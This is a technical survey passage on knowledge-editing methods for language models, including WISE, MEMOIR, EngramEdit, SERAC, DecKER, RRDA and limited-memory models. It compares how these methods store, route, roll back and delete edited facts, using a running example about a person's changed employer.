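Δ(k) measures how far apart the outputs of W and W′ are for the input k. If Δ(k) is above a threshold, the network uses W′. Otherwise it uses W and behaves exactly like the base model. Because this difference determines which matrix is used, the network doesn't need a list of addresses.

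This only works if edited prompts produce large differences and other prompts small ones, so WISE trains for that as well as for the right answer. For an edited prompt e and an irrelevant prompt i, the extra training loss is

max(0, Δ(i) − α) + max(0, β − Δ(e)) + max(0, γ − (Δ(e) − Δ(i)))

The first term pushes Δ below α for irrelevant prompts, the second pushes it above β for edited ones, and the third keeps the two values at least γ apart. WISE then sets the threshold to the smallest Δ among all the edits so far, so one weakly separated edit lowers the threshold for every input.

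To limit interference between edits, WISE divides them into groups, called shards. It trains a separate copy of the side matrix on each shard, changing only a random fraction ρ of the weights. Any two shards overlap on about ρ² of the weights, or 4 percent if ρ = 0.2. WISE then merges the copies into one matrix with Ties-Merge, an existing method for combining separately trained weights. Choosing the weights at random limits the overlap between shards, but edits in the same shard still train the same weights.

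If Mira's two employer edits are in the same shard, training on the later one can overwrite the earlier one, as an editor would want. If they are in different shards, the merge has to combine a change towards Lab N with a change towards Lab P, without any record of which edit is newer.

### MEMOIR: separate columns for separate edits

A different team, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, gives each edit its own small part of the extra matrix. MEMOIR leaves W in place and adds a second matrix M of the same size, which starts out as all zeros. For an edited prompt the layer's output becomes

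Wk + M(m ⊙ k)

Here m is a mask, a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The mask sets most entries of k to zero before M multiplies k. Training on an edit therefore changes only the columns of M where m has a one, and the other columns keep their values from earlier edits.

The mask has to differ between unrelated prompts and stay similar between rewordings of the same prompt. MEMOIR averages the activations over the prompt's tokens, subtracts the average for 100 irrelevant prompts, and selects the largest entries. It then shuffles the selected positions in the same way for every prompt, so two masks overlap as much after the shuffle as before. The shuffle is meant to keep edits out of the columns that receive the strongest activations, where even a small change in weights would disturb many other inputs.

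MEMOIR saves each edit's mask in a list. For each question, it computes a mask and finds the saved mask that differs from it in the fewest positions. If the two share enough of their selected positions, MEMOIR applies the *saved* mask to the question's activations, so the network uses the columns where the edit was written. Otherwise M stays off and the layer returns Wk.

For example, suppose each mask selects four positions, and that "Mira works for" selects 2, 5, 7 and 11. The reworded question "Which lab does Mira work for?" selects 2, 5, 7 and 9. They share three of four positions, an overlap of 0.75, which would pass a threshold of 0.6. MEMOIR then reads columns 2, 5, 7 and 11, but not column 9, where edit 1 wrote nothing. A question that shares only one position has an overlap of 0.25 and gets the base's answer.

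Editing the same prompt twice causes less trouble here than in GRACE. Edit 2 selects the same columns as edit 1 and retrains them to produce Lab P, so both saved masks lead to the updated columns. If edit 2 uses different wording, some of edit 1's columns stay unchanged, and a question whose mask is closer to edit 1's may still get a mixture of the two edits.

Wang and colleagues tested MEMOIR on sequences of up to 15,000 single edits and report that it still outperformed earlier editors. Unlike WISE, MEMOIR doesn't need irrelevant prompts during training to teach the router what to ignore.

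### EngramEdit: a memory the model already has

The designs above attach a new part to a finished model, but some recent models already contain a lookup table that an editor can use. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, DeepSeek's Engram architecture. At each position, the model takes the last few tokens (an n-gram) and looks up a learned vector (an embedding) for that exact sequence. The rest of the network, called the backbone, combines these vectors with its own computation. Disabling Engram's table badly hurts factual recall but largely spares the ability to use information in the prompt, which suggests that many facts depend on the table.

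Cai and colleagues used EngramEdit to edit LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion weights, of which 31.4 billion are in embeddings for n-grams of 2, 3 and 4 tokens. EngramEdit changes only the embeddings that the model looks up at the last token of the subject's name. If "Mira" is one token, then in the prompt "The employer of Mira is" the model looks up "of Mira", "employer of Mira" and "The employer of Mira" at that token. Matching is exact, so there is no similarity threshold. If an input contains none of the edited n-grams, the model's computation is the same as the base model's.

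EngramEdit makes an edit in three steps. First, the model writes four other wordings of the request, mainly by changing the words just before the name, because a new wording can have different n-grams. Second, EngramEdit searches for one vector, δ, that makes the new answer probable across all the wordings when added to the memory's output. Third, it divides δ among the embeddings.

The third step is a least-squares problem, solved for a whole batch of edits at once. Let A have a row for each wording and a column for each n-gram, with a 1 where the wording uses the n-gram and a 0 elsewhere. Let B hold the δ wanted for each wording, and let the rows of U be the updates uⱼ to the embeddings. EngramEdit minimises

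‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives Aᵀ(AU − B) + ΛU = 0, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the penalties λⱼ. The solution is

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

The penalties are higher for n-grams that other text is likely to reuse. In the main experiments, the penalty is λⱼ = 0.05wⱼ + 0.01. For n-grams that never appear in a large sample of Wikipedia, wⱼ is 8 for 2-grams, 2 for 3-grams and 1 for 4-grams. More common n-grams have a higher wⱼ.

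With a single wording, the solution gives each embedding a share of δ proportional to 1/λⱼ. The last column of the table is for an edit with five wordings that all contain "of Mira" but otherwise use different n-grams. Both cases assume n-grams that don't appear in the Wikipedia sample.

| N-gram | Penalty λ | Share of δ, one wording | Share of δ, five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of Mira" | 0.41 | 8% | 31% |
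| "employer of Mira" | 0.11 | 31% | 23% |
| "The employer of Mira" | 0.06 | 57% | 43% |

The penalty puts most of the change where it will affect few other sentences. But a new wording that shares only "of Mira" with the edited prompt gets 8 percent of the change in the first case and 31 percent in the second. This helps explain why generalization on CounterFact was 97.0 percent with the extra wordings and 75.0 percent without them.

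After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, Cai and colleagues measured these percentages:

| | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Locality before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 86.8 |
| ZsRE | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 | 41.6 |

On CounterFact, the strongest weight editor in the comparison, MoEEdit, matched EngramEdit's edit success but reached only 67.1 percent on generalization and 63.5 percent on locality. The penalty on reused n-grams accounts for little of EngramEdit's advantage, since removing it lowered locality by only half a point. Leaving the embeddings of single tokens unchanged mattered far more, as locality fell to 74.6 percent when EngramEdit could also edit them.

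On ZsRE, however, a frozen backbone didn't protect unrelated answers better than changing the weights did. Cai and colleagues compared EngramEdit with six other editors. The four that change the backbone's weights or add trained updates to them ended with higher locality than the unedited model, while EngramEdit and the two that fine-tune the n-gram embeddings directly ended with lower locality. Cai and colleagues point out that locality also rises when wrong answers become right, and the four backbone editors produced more of those corrections. But those four also turned fewer right answers wrong. In a separate 2,000-edit run, they did this to between 0.6 and 3.0 percent of the unrelated answers, compared with 5.3 percent for EngramEdit.

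On CounterFact, most such errors came from updated n-grams that also appeared in unrelated prompts. Of the 17,534 unrelated prompts that the model handled correctly before editing, 567 went wrong afterwards, and 92 percent of these contained at least one updated n-gram, usually from an edit about something else. Among prompts with no updated n-gram, only 0.28 percent went wrong, which Cai and colleagues suggest may be due to rounding.

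Edit success on CounterFact stayed at about 99 percent after 5,000 edits, and the model kept more than 96 percent of its average score on six general tasks. On 3,000 multi-step cases from MQuAKE, the model got about 6 percent right when it answered directly, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to only about 25 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first, though this was nearly three times the best competing result. Writing out an intermediate step can put the next subject's name into the text, which then triggers that subject's edited n-grams.

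Looking up embeddings by words still doesn't give each slot its own embeddings. If a name takes four or more tokens, all three n-grams at its last token lie inside the name, so an employer edit and a birthplace edit use the same three embeddings. If both edits are in one batch and need different changes, the least-squares solution is close to their average. If they are in different batches, the second edit starts from the model the first produced, and the formula has no term to preserve the first. This lets edit 2 replace edit 1 when both change the same slot, but it also puts Mira's birthplace at risk of the damage that Duan and colleagues found in weight editors.

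### LARQL: patch files over a read-only model

The open-source project *LARQL* treats a model's weights as a database. It converts them into a searchable index, called a vindex, and provides a query language for reading and editing the index. The rows of the first feed-forward matrix become the keys, and LARQL interprets the matching values as labels for facts. A user can ask for everything stored about France and get entries such as a capital and a language.

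The index files are read-only. When a user inserts a fact, LARQL writes it to a patch, a small file that records insertions, deletions and updates. Each entry is addressed to a numbered key-value pair in a particular layer. In the project's example, a fact about where a man called John Coyle lives goes into pair 8,821 of layer 26. LARQL reads the base wherever no patch has an entry. Users can stack patches, list them, remove them and share them without sharing the model. One fact takes about 10 kilobytes and a thousand take about 10 megabytes, compared with 8 gigabytes for the full model.

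LARQL can also compile the patches into a new copy of the index or into ordinary model weights. The compiled model needs no special software, which was the main attraction of weight editing, but it no longer keeps the edits separate from the base knowledge, because both sit in the same matrices. The read-only original is still available, so an engineer can keep the patches as the source and treat each compiled model as disposable.

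The published evidence for edit quality is a single demonstration rather than a benchmark. The project inserts one invented fact, that the capital of Atlantis is Poseidon, into Gemma 3 4B and compiles the result. The new model completes "The capital of Atlantis is" with "Pose", the first part of "Poseidon", at 56.91 percent probability. It completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at 67.34 percent, which the project counts as a neighbouring fact preserved. "Paris" is still the top answer, but its probability is 97.91 percent in another session in the project's documentation. That session wasn't a controlled baseline, so the difference may not come from the edit. If it does, inserting one capital lowered the probability of another by about 30 percentage points, and a test that looked only at the top answer would have missed the drop. Divinci AI's *LARQL*, a modified version of the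 same project with its own editing commands, repeats these figures.

### Later edits can still damage earlier ones

Freezing the base protects it, but the edits still have to share the overlay. MEMOIR argues that in earlier systems new updates overwrite old ones, whether the trainable weights belong to the original network or to an added module. The WISE results fit this description. Over 1,000 edits, edit success fell from 98 to 77 percent, while locality, which measures whether answers to unrelated questions are preserved, stayed at 100. In the same test, edit success for DEFER, an overlay that sends edited questions to a small separate model, fell from 68 to 3 percent. These scores don't distinguish overwriting from a router that stops recognising old edits, and both probably contribute.

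One option is to give every edit its own entry, as GRACE does. GRACE kept 93 percent of its edits in the WISE comparison, and a test by Hartvigsen and colleagues suggests that its strict lookup is the reason. When they replaced GRACE's codebook with a memory that blends several stored entries, the score on edited ZsRE questions dropped from 0.96 to 0.27. But strict lookup can also make it hard to recognise a reworded question, as GRACE's 8 percent generalization shows.

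MEMOIR and EngramEdit aim for a middle course in which edits share a little storage. EngramEdit's results show most clearly how the remaining sharing harms edits. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, only 285 of the 22,778 updated n-grams served more than one fact, and these affected 433 facts. Of the 49 edits that failed, 48 were in that group, so the failure rate was 11 percent among facts that share an n-gram and 0.02 percent among the rest. The overall failure rate is therefore low because CounterFact rarely edits the same subject twice. An organisation that keeps updating the employers, titles and addresses of the same people would have far more sharing.

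### Removing one edit

Switching off a whole overlay restores the base in all of these systems, as long as the edits stay separate. EngramEdit's formula adds each update directly to an embedding, which would change the model's own table, but its implementation keeps the updates as separate vectors over a fixed table, so it qualifies as an overlay.

Removing a single edit is harder because of GRACE's expand and split rules, although Hartvigsen and colleagues say that its edits can easily be undone. Deleting edit 2 from the worked example leaves key 1 with a radius of 0.6 instead of its original 1, so the question at distance 0.8, which returned Lab N before edit 2, still returns Lab M. And when 137 keys hold 1,000 edits, deleting one key removes about seven edits on average.

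WISE merges its edits into one matrix, so there is no separate entry for each edit that an engineer could delete. In MEMOIR, an engineer could delete an edit's saved mask to stop the router from selecting that edit, but the edit's values would remain in columns that other edits also use. LARQL removes whole patches, so an engineer who wants to remove facts individually needs to put each fact in its own patch file.

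Cai and colleagues tested selective removal on 5,850 prompts where EngramEdit had succeeded. For each prompt, they switched off only the updates for the fact in question, which covered fewer than five n-grams on average. The model went back to favouring the old answer on 5,228 of the prompts, almost as many as when they switched off all 9,253 updates. Switching off the same number of unrelated updates never had this effect. Selective removal therefore comes close to a rollback for facts with their own n-grams. When two edits share an n-gram, the system keeps only their combined update, so switching it off removes both changes.

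An engineer who needs exact rollback can keep the original edit requests as the master copy of the edits. To remove an edit, the engineer rebuilds the overlay from the remaining requests, in the same order and with the same random settings.

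## The case for keeping edits as readable records outside the network

An overlay inside the network keeps edits apart from the base, but its entries are vectors and matrix columns that nobody can read. Systems that keep records outside the network store each edit as the original request. Edit 1 stays a line of text, "Mira works for Lab N", which the system fetches when it is relevant to a question.

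Anyone can check a readable record of an edit against its source, date it, correct it or delete it. The record doesn't depend on one network's activations, so it also works with other models, including commercial ones whose weights the engineer can't open. But the system has to find the right record for each question and follow it when answering, even though the base model's weights still encode the old answer, Lab M.

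### SERAC: a memory, a classifier and a second model

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which avoids the conflict with the base by having a different model answer. SERAC adds three parts to a frozen base. The *edit memory* is a list of edits in plain text. The *scope classifier* is a small network that estimates the probability g(z, x) that an input x is in the scope of an edit z. The *counterfactual model* is a small language model that reads the edit and the input and produces h(z, x), the answer that would be right if the edit were true.

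For each input, SERAC scores every edit in memory and takes the most probable one, z*. Then

answer(x) = h(z*, x) if g(z*, x) ≥ 0.5; base(x) otherwise

This is the database's lookup rule with an estimated probability in place of an exact match. If no edit's probability reaches 0.5, the base model answers as it did before.

Both networks learn from a set of example edits, each with inputs inside and outside its scope. The classifier minimises the average of

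−log g(z, x_in) − log(1 − g(z, x_out))

This loss is small when in-scope inputs get probabilities near 1 and out-of-scope inputs get probabilities near 0. The counterfactual model minimises the average of

−log p(y_in | z, x_in)

where y_in is the right answer to the in-scope input once the edit holds. The base appears in neither formula. Mitchell and colleagues could therefore use the same trained editor with T5 models of several sizes, and its scores hardly changed.

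Neither network changes when a new edit arrives, because SERAC only adds a line to the memory. Deleting that line leaves the system exactly as if the edit had never been added, a clean rollback that GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR lack. But the order of the edits has no effect, so if both of Mira's employer records stay in memory, SERAC uses whichever one the classifier scores higher for the wording of the question. To make SERAC use edit 2, an engineer has to delete edit 1 or add a rule based on dates.

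The usual classifier turns the edit and the input into two vectors and computes the probability as g = exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. The 0.5 threshold then means d² ≤ ln 2, or a distance of at most about 0.83. SERAC therefore works like GRACE with one fixed radius, but in a space trained to put rewordings inside the radius and other questions outside it. A slower version of the classifier reads the edit and the input together.

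In 2022 SERAC did far better than its competitors on hard questions. Mitchell and colleagues applied ten edits at a time to T5-large, a model with 770 million weights. On ordinary rewordings, SERAC's edit success was 98.6 percent, compared with 94.4 percent for a simple cache of past edits. When they added true-or-false questions and questions whose answers follow from the edit, SERAC scored 91.3 percent and the cache 51.5 percent. SERAC changed 2.8 percent of out-of-scope answers in this harder test. With 75 edits, its performance barely fell, while MEND and ENN, two editors that update weights, changed out-of-scope answers at a higher rate than they made successful edits.

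Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier. On the harder in-scope questions, the counterfactual model was right 98.7 percent of the time when given the correct edit, but the classifier recognised only 85.5 percent of these questions as in scope. In a fact-checking task, among closely related claims that an edit should not affect, the classifier recognised only 70.6 percent as out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a single vector may not capture the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 deaths. A classifier that read the edit and the claim together cut the share of wrongly changed answers in this task from 24.7 to 7.4 percent.

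A routing mistake is serious because the small counterfactual model answered only 12.3 percent of easy out-of-scope questions correctly and 4.2 percent of hard ones. If the classifier sends the question about Mira's birthplace to this model, the user will probably get a wrong answer, even if the base model would have answered correctly. A request for a short biography of Mira raises a similar problem, because the counterfactual model would have to write all of it.

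Retrieval added little delay. With T5-large, an out-of-scope question took 92 milliseconds instead of 87, and an in-scope one took only 31 because the smaller model answered it. The two extra networks added about half a gigabyte of memory, and each edit added about 3 kilobytes. For a store that keeps growing, Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the base model to imitate the whole system and then clearing the store. That would limit the store's size, but it would also put the edits into the weights and lose the readable records.

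### Putting the record in the prompt

In-context editing uses the base model itself to answer. The system places the record before the question and sends both as one prompt. This needs no access to the weights, so it works with models available only through an online service.

The main objection is that nobody trained the base model to prefer a record to its own knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues tested this by giving T5-large the records that SERAC's classifier had retrieved and letting it answer in place of the counterfactual model. Edit success fell from 98.6 to 48.7 percent on ordinary questions and from 91.3 to 27.8 percent on harder ones. The classifier was the same, so the difference came from how the two models used the record. Later models follow their prompts better, but for some facts they still answer from base knowledge instead of the record.

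IKE, the in-context editor that Yao and colleagues tested, adds three kinds of examples to the prompt. "Copy" examples state the new fact, "update" examples rephrase it, and "retain" examples state related facts that should not change. For edit 1, a retain example could give Mira's birthplace.

The best mix differs from one edit to another. In their 2026 study of reinforcement learning for in-context editing, Wang and colleagues trained a selector that adds examples one at a time and decides when to stop. Its reward is

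r = R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂

where R is 1 if the model gives the new answer, C₁ is 1 if it fails on a rewording, C₂ is 1 if it gets a neighbouring fact wrong, and the λs are fixed penalties. On Llama-3.2-3B, the new selector preserved 63.4 percent of neighbouring facts, up from 41.0 percent for the one trained only to produce the new answer. Edit success also rose, to 91.1 percent, while success on rewordings fell slightly, from 79.1 to 77.7 percent. More than a third of the neighbouring facts still came out wrong, although no weight had changed. Keeping a record outside the network protects the weights, but once the record is in the prompt it can affect any answer.

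The examples also take up space in every prompt. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to replace IKE's long editing prompt with a much shorter one that has the same effect.

### Planning the answer before looking up the facts

A record can also disrupt the model's reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an edit changes the author of the First Folio from William Shakespeare to Hendrik Lorentz. The model is given the edited fact and asked for the official language of the author's country. It responds that the fact is wrong, tries to correct it, and never gets to the author's country.

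The team measured this effect on 300 multi-step questions from MQuAKE with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each method with the original facts and again with the edited ones. They also listed the relations each chain of reasoning used, such as "author" and "citizenship", and measured how similar the lists from the original and edited runs were. An edit changes the names in the chain but not the relations, so the similarity should be close to 1.

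| Method | Where it puts edits | Accuracy before editing | Accuracy after editing | Similarity of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | weights | 61.0% | 3.7% | 0.29 |
| MeLLo | prompt | 55.0% | 6.0% | 0.34 |
| PokeMQA | prompt | 69.7% | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| EditCoT | prompt | 61.0% | 25.0% | 0.61 |
| DecKER | blanks in a fixed plan | 58.0% | 47.3% | 1.00 |

DecKER, the team's own method, prompts the model to write out the steps with blanks in place of names before giving it any edits. For "Which city does Mira work in?" the plan would be "Mira works for [1]. [1] is in [answer]", with a note that the first blank must be an organisation and the second a city.

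DecKER then fills the blanks in order, searching the stored edits at each step. It checks whether the best record's similarity score is above 1.5 and whether that score is more than 0.1 higher than the next-best record's. The edit applies if both checks pass and is rejected if both fail. If only one passes, the model judges whether the original version of the fact would have filled the blank. For Mira, DecKER copies "Lab N" from the record into the first blank. No record gives a city for Lab N, so the model fills the second blank itself with "Lyon".

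The accuracy figures are better evidence than the similarity of 1.00, which follows from the design because DecKER uses the same plan before and after the edit. DecKER also avoids the base model's resistance to the edit, since the program copies the new object into the blank without needing the model to accept it. But if the store holds both of Mira's employer edits, their scores will be nearly equal and the second check will fail. The model then has to judge whether an edit applies, not which of the two is current.

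On the full set of 3,000 questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DecKER scored 57.8 percent, and a version that writes six plans and selects among them scored 59.0. EditCoT scored 36.0 and AlphaEdit 7.0. RAE, which searches a knowledge graph, scored 54.3, but the team had stopped it from looking up unedited facts in Wikidata so that all methods had the same information. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on questions about real changes in the world, EditCoT scored 74.5 percent, ahead of the six-plan version of DecKER at 70.8.

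DecKER partly answers Markowitz and colleagues' complaint that looking up edits takes too many model calls. Its single-plan version was the fastest prompt-based method in the DecKER team's timing test, while RAE took more than 24 seconds per question. DecKER also worked with the commercial model GPT-4o-mini, scoring 69.7 percent on 300 questions, compared with 67.0 percent for RAE.

### One adapter to write and one to suppress

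Zhang and Huang (2026), in *When to Write and When to Suppress*, put the record in the prompt and also correct the base with *adapters*, small sets of extra trained weights that the system can switch on or off for each question. When the router in their system, RRDA, finds a relevant record, the system adds it to the prompt and switches on the edit adapter, which favours the new object. Otherwise, the system leaves the prompt unchanged and switches on the locality adapter, which favours the old object.

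Let s(x, y) be the average log-probability per token of answer y after prompt x. The edit adapter's training combines the usual loss for predicting the new answer with a ranking loss:

log(1 + exp(m − s(x, new) + s(x, old)))

The ranking loss is large when the old answer leads and shrinks towards zero once the new answer leads by more than the margin m. The locality adapter learns from irrelevant prompts with the two answers swapped:

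log(1 + exp(m′ − s(x, old) + s(x, new)))

Zhang and Huang compared four kinds of routing rule. The simplest uses a record if the question contains the record's subject. The second also requires words from the record's relation. The third is a small neural network that learns from the words in matching and non-matching pairs. The fourth compares sentence embeddings, which are vectors meant to capture overall meaning. The table gives the main results for the two datasets, with separate scores for irrelevant prompts.

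| Dataset | Routing rule | Correct decisions | Irrelevant prompts left without a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | subject | 86.3% | 98.0% |
| CounterFact | neural network | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| CounterFact | embeddings | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| ZsRE | subject | 61.5% | 0.0% |
| ZsRE | subject and relation | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| ZsRE | embeddings | 90.7% | 90.0% |

Different rules work best on different datasets because the irrelevant prompts differ. In Zhang and Huang's version of ZsRE, these prompts often keep the subject and change the relation. For example, a question about Mira's birthplace may follow an edit to her employer, and the subject rule then retrieves the employer record every time. CounterFact's neighbour prompts, such as one about a colleague's employer, have embeddings similar to the edit's. On multi-step questions from MQuAKE, which may share few words with the record, the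 embedding rule was right every time and the next-best rule 77.7 percent of the time.

Zhang and Huang used validation data to choose the neural network for CounterFact and embeddings for the other two datasets. A deployed system would receive all these kinds of questions together, so it could not choose a rule by dataset.

They tested 1,000 edits from each dataset and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the wanted object a higher score than the competing object. This is close to the looser test of edit success that Meng and colleagues used. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and combine results on edited prompts, rewordings and irrelevant prompts.

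| Setting | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 41.4% | 43.8% | 29.3% |
| Record, no adapter | 78.6% | 84.1% | 92.3% |
| Record and the better of two single-adapter methods | 79.3% | 85.3% | 93.3% |
| Record and both of RRDA's adapters | 81.8% | 89.5% | 99.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the record. The locality adapter helped most on ZsRE, where the full system got 88.0 percent of irrelevant prompts right, compared with 76.0 percent for the record alone. On MQuAKE, removing the locality adapter made no difference because the router sent almost every prompt to the edit adapter. That test was also easier than the standard one because each record contained all the edits its question needed. On CounterFact, accuracy on reworded prompts was still only 62.8 percent.

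SERAC and GRACE guarantee that a question with no matching edit gets exactly the base's answer, but the locality adapter does not. On CounterFact, the adapters without any record raised the score on irrelevant prompts from the base's 87.9 percent to 92.0 percent. This improved accuracy, but it also changed the system's responses to questions outside the edit's scope. The adapter can also make a routing mistake worse. If the router misses a rewording of the question about Mira's employer, the system switches on an adapter that makes the answer Lab M more likely.

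Deleting a record may not fully undo an edit. When the record text was removed from MQuAKE prompts, the adapters still raised the preference for the new answer from 17.3 to 38.3 percent on reworded prompts. Some of this increase could come from a general tendency to favour new objects, but an engineer would have to test for that before treating the deletion as a rollback.

### A base that learns to look facts up

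SERAC, DecKER and RRDA all have to override an old fact that the base model has already learned. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, instead change pretraining so that the base model contains less to override. Their limited memory language models (LMLMs) learn to fetch facts about people, places and other entities from a database.

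The team first used a language model to mark up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Before the date in "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", for example, it inserted a query for (Napoleon, Birth Date) and the value that the database would return. This produced 54.6 million triples. Training then uses the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, with one change:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

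Here mₜ is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for every other token. The model therefore learns to write the query but isn't trained to predict the returned value. It still has to predict the date in the next sentence, but it can copy that from the lookup.

When the finished model writes a query, a program finds the closest entry by comparing embeddings and inserts that entry's value into the text. If no entry has a similarity of at least 0.6, the program can return "unknown". Edit 1 then changes one database row, addressed by the slot (Mira, employer).

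An LMLM with 382 million weights wrote biographies in which a trusted source supported 31.9 percent of the factual statements. A standard model of the same size, trained on the same text without lookups, reached 14.0 percent, and the much larger LLaMA2-7B reached 34.0. Without its database, the LMLM's score fell to 12.8 percent. On T-REx, a test of completing factual sentences, removing the database lowered its score from 58.1 to 38.5 percent, while the standard model scored 52.0. The weights therefore still hold some facts, or at least enough to guess many of the missing words. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains and say the model needs some to write useful queries.

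Training an LMLM took 1.72 times as much computation as standard pretraining, and generating each token took 2.21 times as long. Marking up the text, which is done only once, took more computation than training the standard model and brings the total to about 3.2 times that of standard pretraining. An LMLM also depends more on outside infrastructure than SERAC does. If SERAC loses its memory, the user still has the original base model, but an LMLM without its database scores below a standard model on both factual tests.

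To test editing, Zhao and colleagues changed database entries and asked 1,000 multi-step questions from a corrected version of MQuAKE. The LMLM scored 69.6 percent, compared with 61.8 for GWalk, which searches a graph, and 19.3 for MeLLo. The LMLM had an advantage because the team had first trained it on 5,334 other questions from the same dataset. It also used the benchmark's own clean set of triples as its database, so its score is an upper bound. The other two methods had a different advantage, because they were run with a model that has 7 billion weights.

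### What remains after a deletion

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They removed the database entries for 5 percent of the data and compared the result with a model that had never trained on that data. The two did not differ significantly (p = 0.31 for an LMLM built from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where p above 0.05 counts as success). NPO, which removes knowledge by further training, also passed with p = 0.14, but its score for general usefulness was 0.45, against 0.55 for the LMLM.

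A single p-value can't show whether individual facts survive deletion. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) therefore tested 12,228 deletions one at a time, using the public LMLM with 382 million weights. They asked each question under three conditions: with the fact in the database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval switched off. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11 percent of the time, so its weights were almost never the source of that answer.

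With retrieval on, the model still gave the deleted answer 0.7 percent of the time with the original database and up to 13.6 percent of the time with databases designed to make deletion difficult. In an example from the database type with the 13.6 percent rate, deleting the triple that gives Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States left another triple that listed it as the seat of government for "Government of United States", and the model found the answer there. Accuracy for this type was only about 33 percent before deletion, so the score after deletion was still around two fifths of what it had been.

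Part of this may be because the audit program returned the closest entry, instead of "unknown", when none reached the 0.6 threshold. A stricter setting might have recovered fewer answers, but it wouldn't remove a duplicate that closely matches the query. For example, deleting (Mira, employer, Lab M) would leave a separate triple listing Mira among Lab M's staff. Raeesi and Roed suggest storing different names and phrasings as pointers to a single record, so one deletion covers them all.

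### Beyond triples, and models that already exist

Triples limit what an LMLM can store, and a badly worded query can miss the right triple. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written query with the model's own activation vector at the point where it needs a fact. The database returns a readable piece of text linked to its source document. In a model with 360 million weights, this raised accuracy on PopQA, a question set with many obscure subjects, from 26.6 percent with triples to 46.5 percent.

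In an analysis of a version trained on more data, most PopQA errors came from retrieving the wrong fact. The model rarely misused a fact it had retrieved, which is some evidence that a base can learn to defer. But editing is harder, because the keys are vectors that nobody can read. The database also stores a separate entry each time a fact appears in the source text, so changing Mira's employer would mean finding every passage that mentions it.

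All of these models are small, with at most about 1 billion weights, but most organisations want to edit a large existing model. As a compromise, *MemLLM* (2024) fine-tunes an existing model to read from and write to an explicit memory. Engineers can use its published training data to teach this to any model whose weights they can train, without changing the architecture. The model practises using records, but it has already learned the old facts in pretraining, so Lab N in the memory still has to compete with Lab M in the weights.

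## Whether edits stay within their scope

An edit can change too much or too little. An edit that moves Mira from Lab M to Lab N may also change her birthplace, or the model may still answer "Lab M" from its base knowledge when the edit should have changed the answer. Freezing the base helps prevent unintended changes, which is much of the argument for overlays and outside records. But it does nothing to stop the model from giving old answers, and fixing either problem often makes the other worse.

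### What to write and where it may act

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) divides editing into a write problem, finding the change in activations that makes the model produce "Lab N", and an address problem, deciding which inputs should receive that change. The same write can apply too narrowly or too broadly, depending on its address. If the address of edit 1 covers only the prompt "Mira works for", then "Which lab does Mira work for?" still returns Lab M. If it covers everything that mentions her, "Where was Mira born?" may return Lab N.

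Weight editors have addresses too, although nobody sets them directly. ROME has no cut-off, so a question whose key overlaps a little with the edit's gets a little of the change. ALOE leaves the base matrix W frozen and adds a gate for each edit. With one edit, the layer's output for an incoming vector h is

Wh + u g(h), where g(h) = φ(α(v · h̄ − τ))

Here h̄ is h rescaled to length one, v is the address, u is the write, τ is the threshold and α sets how sharply the gate opens. The function φ rises from 0 to 1 and is exactly 0 for weak matches, so a closed gate leaves the layer's output unchanged.

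A small example shows what the threshold does. Suppose that an overlay stores one key for edit 1 and applies the edit to any question whose distance from that key is below t. These are invented distances for eight questions:

| Question | Should edit 1 change the answer? | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| "Mira's employer is …" | yes | 0.3 |
| "Which lab does Mira work for?" | yes | 0.6 |
| "Who pays Mira's salary?" | yes | 1.1 |
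| "Whose payroll is Mira on?" | yes | 1.4 |
| "Where was Mira born?" | no | 0.8 |
| "Which languages does Mira speak?" | no | 1.0 |
| "Which lab does Jonas work for?" | no | 1.3 |
| "In which city is Lab M?" | no | 1.7 |

Add some unrelated questions, all at distances above 3. Changing only t then gives these scores:

| Threshold t | Generalization | Locality, nearby questions | Locality, unrelated questions |
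|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 25% | 100% |

No value of t works for every question, because the question about Mira's birthplace is closer to the key than the one about her salary. Fixing this requires a different distance measure that puts rewordings closer to the key and other questions about Mira farther away.

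ALOE tries to learn such a measure from training examples that include rewordings, inputs the edit should not affect, and prompts with the same subject but a different relation. On 632 CounterFact examples with subjects it had not seen in training, the learned measure ranked the right request above 16 others about the same subject 86 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for raw activations.

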